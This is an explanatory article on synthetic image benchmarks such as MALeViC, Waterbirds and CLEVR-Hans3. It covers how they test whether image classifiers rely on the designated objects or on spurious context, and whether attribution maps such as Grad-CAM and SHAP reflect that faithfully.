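# Synthetic image benchmarks that test whether a classifier uses the target, largest and smallest objects or spurious context

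## Classifiers, spurious context and attribution maps

A synthetic image benchmark with a known label rule consists of computer-drawn scenes, each labelled by applying a fixed rule to a few of its objects. In the clearest case, the task is to decide whether one object, such as a red square, counts as "big", and the answer depends only on its size and the sizes of the largest and smallest objects in the scene. The other objects can change, within limits, without affecting the label, so a researcher can check whether a classifier ignores them and whether a map meant to explain the classifier's answer highlights the objects that matter. MALeViC, the best-documented dataset of this kind, was built to study size adjectives, and using its scenes to test explanations goes beyond that purpose.

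An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. Engineers train the program on pictures that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules for what a cow looks like. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its scores agree with the labels. The engineers then measure accuracy, the fraction of correct answers, on test pictures held back from training.

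### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Training of this kind reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. Most photographs of cows show grass, and if nearly all the training pictures do, a classifier can successfully find cows by detecting grass, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service for this problem in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal.

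Because a handful of pictures is weak evidence, Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on photographs from fixed, automatic wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from locations in its training data and 41% of those from other locations. Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate for new locations was still more than double the rate for training locations. Scenery left inside the box may explain some of this gap, as may differences in lighting or camera, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

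A spurious correlation is a property of the data: a feature, called a spurious cue, tends to occur with a label but plays no part in making that label correct. The correlation can exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water, or come from how someone assembled the dataset, as when a signature appears mostly on pictures of one class. A shortcut is a property of a model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it as occurring only when the model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, so a model trained on data with such a correlation does not necessarily learn a shortcut.

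*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that tests whether a classifier relies on the background to identify a bird. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these images reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images mixed in the same proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

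Newer models with far broader training still show the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained a simple classifier on the features of CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images. The classifier scored 61.6% on the worst combination of bird and background when backgrounds matched birds 95% of the time, and 24.5% when they always matched, where chance is 50%. In this particular case, extra training on objects pasted onto many random backgrounds kept the score on the worst combination above 90%, even when backgrounds always matched.

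An ordinary test can fail to catch a shortcut because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy dataset of white stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separate the two classes in such data: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position. A classifier using any of them would pass a test drawn from the same source. A small network trained on these pictures learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

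### Attribution maps

A fall in accuracy can show that a classifier classifies cows on beaches poorly, but not which part of the image misled it. Attribution maps are intended to locate that part. They give each pixel or region a score intended to measure how much it contributed to the model's output, and are usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Five families of attribution methods are relevant to the discussion below.

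Gradient maps go back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The method approximates a class's score near a given image as a linear function of the pixels, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image. Each pixel's attribution is the absolute value of its entry in w, so a high value marks a pixel where a slight change would move the score a lot. The maps take one backward pass through the network to compute, but they tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

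Class activation maps work further inside the network. A convolutional network, the classic type for images, turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the original method, which projects a class's score back onto the grids from the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM, the common later version, weights each grid by its averaged gradients, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part. The resulting map shows blobs rather than fine detail because, for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grids often have just 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, so a small object may fill less than one cell.

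In occlusion, the most direct approach, the experimenter slides a grey square across the image and records how far the classifier's score drops at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposes this as a way to test whether a model locates the object or relies on its surroundings. The map depends on the size of the square, which the experimenter chooses. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and selects 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

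Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are regions of the image and the payoff v is the model's score. The value of region i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the regions could be revealed, where S is the set of regions revealed before i. With n regions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so practical methods such as SHAP approximate the average. Whoever computes the values must also choose what to put in place of the hidden regions.

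Image transformers split a picture into patches and compute attention weights, which determine how strongly each patch draws on every other patch in each layer. Some researchers use these weights directly as attribution, or combine them across layers using attention rollout. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note that researchers long considered attention inherently interpretable, until later work cast doubt on this.

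### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithful attributions, which match what the model uses, from plausible ones, which match what people expect the model to use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an X-ray example of an attribution that is faithful but not plausible. Suppose every scan with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom, and the model learns to look for the cross. A map that highlights the cross is then correct, but a doctor would think it was a bad map.

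Asking people to rate maps therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies, less obviously, to scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object, because the outline records where a person thinks the evidence is.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, including a coloured square in the corner that correlated with the class. During training they penalised attribution that fell outside the garment. On average, the share of attribution inside the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. The maps had become more plausible, but the models' behaviour had changed far less. Training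 on pictures that showed only the garment raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues also observe that an uncorrected model's maps can score as highly faithful because they highlight the coloured square.

Two common tests of an explanation's faithfulness start from the part of the input it marks as important. The sufficiency test keeps only that part and checks that the model's score holds up, while the comprehensiveness test deletes it and checks that the score falls. If a model can predict the label from either of two cues, a map that marks only one of them passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) consider these two measures and a third, and prove that any two of the three can rank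 the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the term "faithful" leaves choices open that must be settled according to the explanation's purpose.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness to expect from an explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a fully faithful and complete after-the-fact explanation would simply reproduce the model, and they would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than explain its workings. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations always lose some information, and call for assessing faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Their position is more useful for benchmarks, which can measure degrees of faithfulness.

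### Why photographs come without an answer key

Judging whether an attribution map is right requires knowing which pixels the model should have used and which it did use, and for ordinary photographs nobody knows either. In a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, the bill and feet are evidence, but so in a sense is the lake, which a birdwatcher would take into account, and the label "waterbird" doesn't specify which evidence is allowed. What the network computed from those pixels is also unknown, since the map was supposed to reveal it. Domeniconi and colleagues call the ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined" because the right explanation depends on the model, which may have learned something no person would think of. Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 expectation that the pixels with the largest gradients lie on the object is wrong for a model that has learned a shortcut.

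Using more attribution maps does not help, because the methods contradict each other. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes practitioners who run several attribution methods on one model, get conflicting scores and have no way to decide between them.

Accuracy alone also does not show whether a classifier relies on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of background each. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with little change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. These results suggest heavy reliance on backgrounds, but the paper found less evidence of it in CounterAnimals, an existing set of animal photographs split into easy and hard halves to expose such reliance. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy half and 46.6% of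 the hard half, but the share the paper attributed to the background was nearly the same in both, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between similar species, such as jaguar and cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues identified the background errors with an attribution map they designed. The map did well on deletion tests, but the percentages depend on its accuracy.

### What a known rule settles

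The designer of a synthetic scene chooses the classification rule first and then makes images to fit it, so we know which parts of each image should matter. We still don't know which parts a trained model uses. In the synthetic scenes of stars and moons, for example, the intended rule was shape, but the network used position.

Benchmark designers can make it more likely that a classifier relies on the target object instead of the background. Domeniconi and colleagues drew six kinds of geometric figure on busy cartoon backgrounds, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, so that the background carried no information about the label. Their models classified about 99% of test pictures correctly, and they assume from this that the models relied on the figure. The assumption is partly justified, because a model that used only backgrounds could not score 99%. But their ground truth marks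 the whole figure, and a network might use only a corner or a stretch of outline. A faithful attribution map would then cover only part of the marked area and score lower as a result.

Lee and colleagues warn that attributions derived from a synthetic dataset are not guaranteed to match an imperfect model trained on it. In most of their tests, they avoid assuming such a match by building small networks by hand, so that the mechanism is known. These tests can show how an attribution method behaves on a hand-built network, but not what a trained classifier has learned. For a trained classifier, more direct evidence comes from changing one thing in the scene, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes.

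In the cow and waterbird examples, a good classifier would ignore context. Size judgements are different because they require comparison; a big mouse is smaller than a small elephant. When the label depends on the largest and smallest objects in the scene as well as on the target (the object under judgement), those two objects are context that a classifier should use. The useful distinction is therefore between the designated objects, which determine the label under the rule, and irrelevant features, which include both other objects and spurious cues such as a background colour that correlates with "big" in the training images.

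A faithful map of a classifier that has correctly learned the size rule should also highlight the objects being compared with the target. Scoring by overlap with the target alone, the natural choice for birds and garments, would penalise such a map. Some remedies for spurious context are also unsuitable here. The training that Zaazou and Thomas use for Waterbirds encourages the model to represent an object in the same way whatever surrounds it. If the surroundings included the other objects in the scene, a model that learned this perfectly would lose the size comparison needed to decide whether an object is "big".

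## How the target, largest and smallest objects fix the label

MALeViC turns this size comparison into an exact rule. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019) introduced the dataset in *Is the Red Square Big?* to test whether models can learn the meaning of "big" and "small" from pictures. Earlier synthetic datasets mostly treated the two words as names for fixed sizes. In CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them, an object of a given size is always "big" or always "small", so a model can answer from the target alone.

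### Images and tasks

Each image measures 1,478 by 1,478 pixels and shows 5 to 9 coloured objects on a black background. The generating program gives each object one of four shapes (circle, rectangle, square or triangle), one of five colours (red, blue, white, yellow or green), one of ten areas, and a position where it doesn't overlap any other object. Pezzelle and Fernández label the areas from 30 to 120 in steps of 10. These labels stand for pixel counts. Size depends only on area, so a long thin rectangle and a square with the same number of pixels are equally big.

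Every image comes with a sentence about one object, the target, such as "The white square is a small square". The model must decide whether the sentence is true. For each true sentence, the program writes a false one by swapping the adjective. There are four tasks, each with its own dataset. SUP stands for the superlative ("biggest", "smallest"), POS for the positive form (plain "big" and "small"), and SET for a restricted reference set, the objects among which the model must find the largest and smallest.

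| Task | Shapes in a scene | What the sentence is about | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUP1 | one | whether the target is the biggest or smallest | whole scene |
| POS1 | one | whether the target is big or small | whole scene |
| POS | several | whether the target is big or small | whole scene |
| SET+POS | several | whether the target is big or small for its shape | objects of the target's shape |

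Each task has 20,000 image-sentence pairs, which Pezzelle and Fernández split into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They balanced the pairs, with 250 for each of the 80 combinations of shape, colour, adjective and correct answer. A model therefore gains nothing by assuming, for example, that circles or green objects tend to be big.

The target must be the only object that matches its description, which gives colour in SUP1 and POS1 and both colour and shape in the other two tasks. Its area must also lie between 40 and 110, because any area in that range can be "big" in one scene and "small" in another. An object of area 30 is always the smallest or tied for smallest, and one of area 120 is always the largest or tied for largest, so a model could answer questions about them without looking at any other object.

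SET+POS also requires at least three objects to share the target's shape, because a threshold computed from fewer would mean little. The target cannot be the largest or smallest object in the whole scene, which stops a model from getting the answer by ranking all the objects by size and ignoring their shapes.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the three tasks with plain "big" and "small", the label depends on a threshold:

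T = Max − k(Max − Min)

Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest objects in the reference set, and k is a number between 0 and 1. The target counts as "big" if its area exceeds the threshold T. With k = 0.29, the big objects are those in the top 29% of the range of areas, not the largest 29% of the objects. If four out of five objects are close to the top of the range, all four are big. Pezzelle and Fernández treat everything else as small, which is a simplification because a speaker might well call a medium-sized object neither big nor small.

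The formula comes from research on the word "tall". Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", 1 to 9 inches high, and asked them to pick out the tall and the short ones. When the experimenters added four taller or four shorter pimwits, the children's choices shifted. So the children were judging height against the rest of the set, but the experiment did not establish what calculation would match their judgements.

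*How Tall Is Tall?* (Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues, 2009) tested nine candidate rules for predicting which items in a set people call tall. Each of 181 adults saw one set of rectangular objects called pimwits and said which were tall. Some rules were crude, such as a fixed height or a fixed number of the tallest items, while others took account of how the heights were spread. The score for each rule was the average gap, per item, between the share of people who called the item tall and the probability the rule gave it. A fixed height did worst, with a gap of 0.283. Three rules did best, with nearly equal gaps: a cut-off some number of standard deviations above the mean (0.094), the top k% of the range (0.098), and a statistical model that sorts the items into clusters and calls the tallest cluster tall (0.098).

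A second experiment, with 107 adults and six sets of items, was designed to distinguish between the three rules. It ruled out the standard-deviation rule, whose best overall setting labelled a middle group of items as certainly tall when people were unsure about them. The range and cluster rules still performed equally well. The best value of k for the range rule across both experiments was 29%, which is the 0.29 used in MALeViC.

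Schmidt and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the same rule, with the same k, holds for "big". Pezzelle and Fernández assume that it does. This assumption leaves a gap in an account of how people talk, but it is a much smaller problem for a benchmark, where the program that generates the images applies the rule and the classifier has to recover it.

The range rule compares the target with a threshold set only by the sizes of the largest and smallest objects, so a researcher can change the remaining objects and know that the label still holds. If the threshold depended on the mean and standard deviation instead, every object's size would affect it. The cluster rule has a similar drawback, since changing a mid-sized object can change how the others group together.

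### Why the labels contain noise

People differ in how large an object must be before they call it "big". *Asking questions with a big impact*, a University of Amsterdam study, examines how listeners adapt to another person's reading of "big" and "small". To imitate this variation between people, Pezzelle and Fernández draw a new k for every scene from a normal distribution with mean 0.29 and standard deviation 0.066, so about 95% of the draws fall between 0.16 and 0.42. The same change in k moves the threshold T further when the sizes in a scene span a wider range. One standard deviation shifts T by about 6 in a scene with sizes from 30 to 120, but by less than 3 in a scene with sizes from 60 to 100.

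The image does not show which k the program drew. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly with k = 0.29 would therefore disagree with the label whenever the drawn k moved the threshold past the target's size. Pezzelle and Fernández found that this happens in 3% of cases, so the maximum accuracy is 97% for POS1, POS and SET+POS. Their best models reached roughly 94% on POS, about three points below that maximum. SUP1 has no k, so a model can in principle reach 100%.

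The disagreements involve targets close to the threshold. Most of these targets count as big, because the "big" part of the range is narrower and lies entirely near the threshold.

### The largest object weighs more than the smallest

Multiplying out the formula gives T = (1 − k)·Max + k·Min, or, with k at 0.29:

T = 0.71·Max + 0.29·Min

Adding 10 to the largest object's size raises the threshold by 7.1, and adding 10 to the smallest object's size raises it by 2.9. Both changes make it harder for the target to count as big, but the largest object has about two and a half times the weight. The largest object has more weight in practically every MALeViC scene, because Pezzelle and Fernández chose the standard deviation of k to keep k below 0.5, where the two objects would count equally.

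In many scenes, the exact size of the smallest object does not affect the label. For example, a target of area 80 is small if the largest object measures 110 or 120, whatever the smallest measures. If the target is the largest object, it is big as long as anything in the scene is smaller. The exact size of the smallest object matters only when the largest measures 90 or 100. With 90, the target is big if the smallest measures 50 or less, and with 100, only if the smallest measures 30. Testing whether a classifier uses the smallest object therefore requires scenes where that object's size can change the label.

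### Two worked scenes

The scenes below are made up for illustration. Each has four objects, while MALeViC scenes have at least five, but adding a fifth object of area 70 would not change any of the thresholds. The arithmetic assumes that the ten areas are evenly spaced, as their labels suggest. The target always has an area of 80. The last column gives the chance that the target would be labeled "big" if the program drew k at random, as it does in MALeViC.

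| Scene | Areas | T at k = 0.29 | Label | Chance of "big" with random k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene | 30, 50, **80**, 120 | 93.9 | small | 1% |
| Largest shrinks to 90 | 30, 50, **80**, 90 | 72.6 | big | 97% |
| The 50 grows to 70 | 30, 70, **80**, 120 | 93.9 | small | 1% |
| Second scene | 30, 70, **80**, 100 | 79.7 | big | 53% |
| Smallest grows to 60 | 60, 70, **80**, 100 | 88.4 | small | under 0.1% |

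In the first scene, shrinking the largest object from 120 to 90 lowers the threshold by 21.3 and changes the target's label to "big", although the target has not changed. Enlarging the object of size 50 to 70 does not change the label, because that object was neither the largest nor the smallest. A classifier that has learned the rule should change its answer after the first edit but not after the second.

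The second scene shows that the smallest object can also decide the label. Raising that object from 30 to 60 increases the threshold by 8.7, which changes the label because the target was only 0.3 above the threshold. Such a narrow margin is a problem in practice because, with a random k, the label of the unedited scene is close to 50/50, and a classifier that calls the target small has made no real mistake. A scene of 30, 70, 80 and 90 works better. Its threshold is 72.6, and raising the 30 to 70 increases the threshold to 84.2, so the target changes from big to small with some margin both before and after the edit.

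An edited scene also needs the same k as the original, because a newly drawn k could flip the label even if the edit would not. The simplest solution is to fix k at 0.29 throughout, which departs from MALeViC but removes the noise and raises the ceiling accuracy to 100%.

### What "irrelevant" means under the rule

The designated objects in these scenes are the target, the largest and the smallest. The fourth object is irrelevant to the label as long as its area stays within the range set by the smallest and largest. In the first scene, those two are already at the ends of MALeViC's scale, so the fourth object, with area 50, can take any of the ten areas. In the second scene, the fourth object, with area 70, can take any area from 30 to 100. At 110, it becomes the largest object, which raises the threshold to 86.8 and changes the target's label to small.

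Editing a designated object can also make a different object the largest or smallest. If the object of size 120 in the first scene shrinks to 60, the target becomes the largest object and counts as big for any k above zero. A model can label such cases correctly by ranking the objects, without using a threshold, and Pezzelle and Fernández built separate hard test sets that exclude these cases.

Ties can also stop an edit from working. When two objects share the largest area, shrinking one of them doesn't change Max, so an edit that should matter has no effect. If the program draws the areas independently, as the paper's description suggests, more than one object has the largest area in about 23% of five-object scenes and 39% of nine-object scenes, and ties for the smallest area are equally common. Scenes meant for editing should therefore have a single largest and a single smallest object.

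However, a model cannot skip the irrelevant objects, because nothing in the image marks the largest and smallest, and it can find them only by comparing sizes. To rule out the 50 as the smallest object, it has to process the 50. A model that follows the rule perfectly will therefore process every object in the reference set, even though small changes to most of them don't change its answer. This makes it harder to decide how much attribution the irrelevant objects should receive.

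*Big Generalizations with Small Data* (Pezzelle and Fernández, 2019), a follow-up on the same dataset, uses "relevant" loosely. It counts every object of the target's shape as relevant in SET+POS, since the model must evaluate them all. A benchmark for attribution needs a stricter standard, under which most of those objects are irrelevant because their exact sizes don't affect the label.

SET+POS also contains objects that can take any size without changing the correct answer. Suppose a scene has three rectangles of areas 40, 80 (the target) and 90, along with two circles of areas 30 and 120. The target is compared only with the other rectangles, so the threshold is 75.5 and the target is a big rectangle. If the circles counted, the threshold would be 93.9 and the target would be small. A model has to recognise the circles as circles, but it doesn't need to measure them. If its answer changes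 when one of them grows, it is using the wrong reference set or something outside the rule.

The formula for the label doesn't use the position of any object, including the target, largest and smallest objects. Moving the largest object to the other side of the picture or repainting it doesn't change the label, provided the sentence still picks out the same target.

### From sentences to a plain image classifier

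The models that Pezzelle and Fernández tested take an image and a sentence and answer "true" or "false", so the same image can have either answer. In *Big Generalizations with Small Data*, they use this to alter some of the training pairs without changing any images, by reversing both the adjective and the answer. The true-or-false format is awkward for attribution maps because part of the evidence is in the words, and the map breaks down the score for "true", which means "big" with one sentence and "small" with another.

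If the target always has the same colour, the classifier doesn't need a sentence to identify it. For example, one could keep only the POS1 pairs about a red object. The target in POS1 is always the only object of its colour, so each of these images has exactly one red object. One could then discard the sentences and label each image with the target's size, which is "big" if the sentence said "big" and was true or said "small" and was false, and "small" otherwise. Since MALeViC balances its five colours, this leaves 4,000 of the 20,000 pairs, half of them with a big target, though some pairs may share an image. The result is an ordinary two-class image classification task in which the classifier has to learn from the training labels that the red object matters.

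To study attribution, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) built a task of this kind from MALeViC in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. They kept images in which exactly one object is red and every object is a square or a rectangle, so that a rectangular box could mark out each one. They then added mirrored copies, which have the same labels because mirroring preserves every area, for a total of 4,800 training images. A small convolutional network trained on these images labelled the red object correctly in 91.5% of 200 test images. Cinà and colleagues hold that only the target, largest and smallest objects should affect the network's answer.

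In this version, the target is the red object, so the label depends on colour as well as size. Suppose the object of size 80 in the first worked scene is red. Recolouring it blue and the object of size 120 red makes the larger one the target and changes the correct label from small to big, although no size has changed. The colours of the other objects don't matter as long as none of them is red. If two objects are red, the question has no single answer.

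Dropping the sentence still leaves a cue that the rule itself creates, the target's own area. MALeViC excludes targets of 30 and 120, and both labels are possible at every area in between, but they are far from equally likely. With k at 0.29, a target of 110 is small only if the scene contains an object of 120 and nothing below 90. A target of 40 is big only if every other object is 30 or 40 and at least one is 30. A classifier could therefore label many images correctly by learning that a large red patch means "big", without comparing the target with other objects. A benchmark can remove this cue by using each target area equally often in scenes that make it big and in scenes that make it small. The edited scenes above do this for a target of 80, and the same method works for the other areas, though few arrangements are available at 40 and 110.

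## How a spurious cue is added and its strength controlled

A program that draws scenes can choose an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a mid-sized object, independently of the label, so that the colour carries no information about the label. It can also make the colour a spurious cue by tying it to the label. For example, it might pair blue with "big" and green with "small", then use the matching colour with a chosen probability p and the other colour otherwise. The value of p controls how well the colour predicts the label in the training images.

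With two colours and two equally common labels, colour and label are independent at p = 0.5 and perfectly correlated at p = 1. Their correlation is 2p − 1, or 0.9 at p = 0.95. Colour also helps a classifier when p is below 0.5, because the classifier can learn the reverse pairing, in which green goes with "big". With more classes, the cue and label are independent at a lower p, such as 0.1 for the ten classes of clothing pictures used by Dembinsky and colleagues.

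*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) varied p from 0.025 to 0.975 in experiments with photographs of everyday scenes, where the model had to detect one object and a second object served as the cue. Each object appeared in half of the 2,000 training photographs at every value of p. Otherwise, changing p could also change how common the label is.

Even a high p does not guarantee that a classifier learns the shortcut, so a researcher also needs a test set in which the program chooses the cue at random, regardless of the class. With synthetic scenes, the researcher can draw each test scene twice and change only the cue, so only the cue can explain a difference in accuracy. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) used coloured borders as the cue and added a more direct test, in which the borders surrounded plain grey with no object to classify.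 Any accuracy above chance on those images must come from the border.

### An illustration with the size task

In this hypothetical example, the target is always red, as in the version of the size task without sentences. The program samples the sizes, works out the label, and then picks one irrelevant object at random. It paints that object blue or green, with the colour matching the label with probability p, and paints all the other non-target objects white or yellow. The table compares a model that uses only this colour with one that applies the size rule with k = 0.29. "Reversed" means that the colour matches the label with probability 1 − p.

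| p in training | Colour only, tie kept | Colour only, tie cut | Colour only, tie reversed | Size rule, any test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 97% |

At p = 0.95, the two models differ by only two points of training accuracy. A real network could easily lose those two points through small measurement errors; the best networks of Pezzelle and Fernández reached about 94% on the POS task, less than colour alone would give here. When the tie between colour and label is cut, the colour-only model falls to 50% and the rule stays at 97%. A model could also score 50% by guessing. Reversing the tie distinguishes the two cases, because a guessing model would still score 50%, while a model that follows colour would drop to 5%.

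Above p = 0.97, colour predicts the label better than the rule does, because the random k adds noise to the labels. The noise also makes colour useful at lower values of p. In the earlier scene with areas of 30, 70, 80 and 100, the target has a 53% chance of being "big", so a prediction based on the sizes is right only about half the time, whereas one based on colour is right 95% of the time. A model that has learned the rule perfectly can therefore raise its training accuracy by using colour in close cases. Fixing k at 0.29 removes this advantage.

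The few training images that contradict the cue can greatly affect accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training images in which bird and background did not match. Without those images, the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in the training set, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

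### Where the cue appears in the image

Cues with the same p can differ greatly. In Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the cue is a grey patch in a corner. According to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), the patch's shade corresponds exactly to the digit in training and is unrelated to it at test. An attribution map can easily show whether a model uses the patch or the digit, because they occupy different pixels.

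Other cues are harder to locate. In experiments on medical images, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used small squares in some cases and faint noise across the whole image in others. The noise overlaps with the rest of the image, so a map has no separate region to highlight. The Squares dataset, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), falls between these two cases. A classifier has to decide whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar dataset in which the cue matched the label in 98% of training images, and tested on 1,000 images in which every combination of label and cue was equally common.

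A designer can also create a spurious correlation without altering any image, by keeping mostly the examples in which the label and an existing feature agree. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, treats this selection and the insertion of a new feature as separate mechanisms. For MALeViC, selection would mean discarding scenes instead of repainting objects. Repainting is safer because discarding scenes can also change the distribution of other features, such as the number of objects per scene.

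### Correlations that survive balancing

Even if the program balances shapes and colours and draws every size independently, the size rule leaves correlations in the data. The strongest is between the label and the target's area. The next table gives the chance that a target of each area is big, assuming that k is 0.29 and the program draws areas independently from ten evenly spaced values.

| Target's area | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
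|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five objects in scene | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4% | 11% | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% |
| Nine objects in scene | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% | 39% | 96% | 99.9% |

If "big" and "small" are equally common, a model can score about 86% in five-object scenes and 91% in nine-object scenes by ignoring every other object and calling the target big when its area is 90 or more. The network that Cinà and colleagues trained did about as well on their version of the task, so its accuracy alone cannot show that it compared the target with any other object.

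A size benchmark should report a target-only baseline as well as the usual 50% for chance. The simplest version predicts the label from the target's area. Another trains the same network on images with everything but the target blacked out, so it can also use any cue in the target's position or shape. If a classifier does no better than these baselines, its accuracy is not evidence that it uses the largest and smallest objects.

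Two weaker correlations involve the rest of the scene. Under the same assumptions, a target with an area from 40 to 110 is big in 35% of five-object scenes but 31% of nine-object scenes, because extra objects tend to raise the maximum. The irrelevant objects also tend to be larger when the target is small, because a larger maximum both raises the threshold and leaves more room for them, so their sizes carry some information about the label across the dataset. Removing a colour correlation does not remove these two. The designer has to match the scenes for target area and number of objects, or else measure how well a model could perform by using these correlations.

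### Traffic signs in town and country

More realistic scenes make such matching harder. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses six rendered datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 types of sign. The datasets differ only in their backgrounds and in how much the camera angle varies (not at all, moderately or a lot). In three, each sign appears in the surroundings where traffic rules make it most likely, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the program picks the surroundings at random.

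The team chose 70 urban and 70 natural backgrounds and tried to balance them, but 13 of the urban ones are night scenes, compared with 4 of the natural ones, so darkness is a slight clue that a background is urban. The colours of the signs were also hard to balance, because nearly all German warning triangles are red and black.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP to measure the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. When the background was correlated with the sign class in training, this share was lower in eight of nine comparisons under Kernel SHAP, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and in seven of nine under Grad-CAM, by 0.4 to 12.8 points. Varying the camera angle had no clear effect.

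These differences are small, but the background was not much help in this task, because two kinds of surroundings can rule out some of the 82 signs without identifying any one of them. All the networks scored above 99% on test pictures with and without the tie. When the tie was present at test, the networks trained with it consistently scored higher than the others, by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

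The range of sign shapes had a larger effect on the Kernel SHAP results. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points. They suggest that a network trained on several shapes uses the surroundings to make out the sign's outline. Some of the rise may instead be because the single-shape networks had only 25 types of sign to tell apart. Still, the result supports their warning that attention to the background is not necessarily a fault. The same applies to the size task, where a network may need the pixels just outside an object to measure it.

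### A cue on the object itself

In the traffic sign pictures, the cue and the sign occupy different parts of the image. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of CLEVR-style three-dimensional scenes in which the objects determine the class. By contrast with the traffic sign pictures, in two of the three classes one of those objects also carries a spurious cue.

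| Class | Objects that define it | Cue in training and validation | At test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube, large cylinder | the large cube is grey | cube of any colour |
| 2 | small sphere, small metal cube | the small sphere is metal | sphere of metal or rubber |
| 3 | large blue sphere, small yellow sphere | none | no change |

A standard convolutional network scored 99.6% on the validation images, which contain the same cues as the training images, and 70.3% on the test images. Each cue appeared in every training image of its class, so p was the same for both, but the network did not rely on them equally. The grey cube caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the metal sphere caused little of it.

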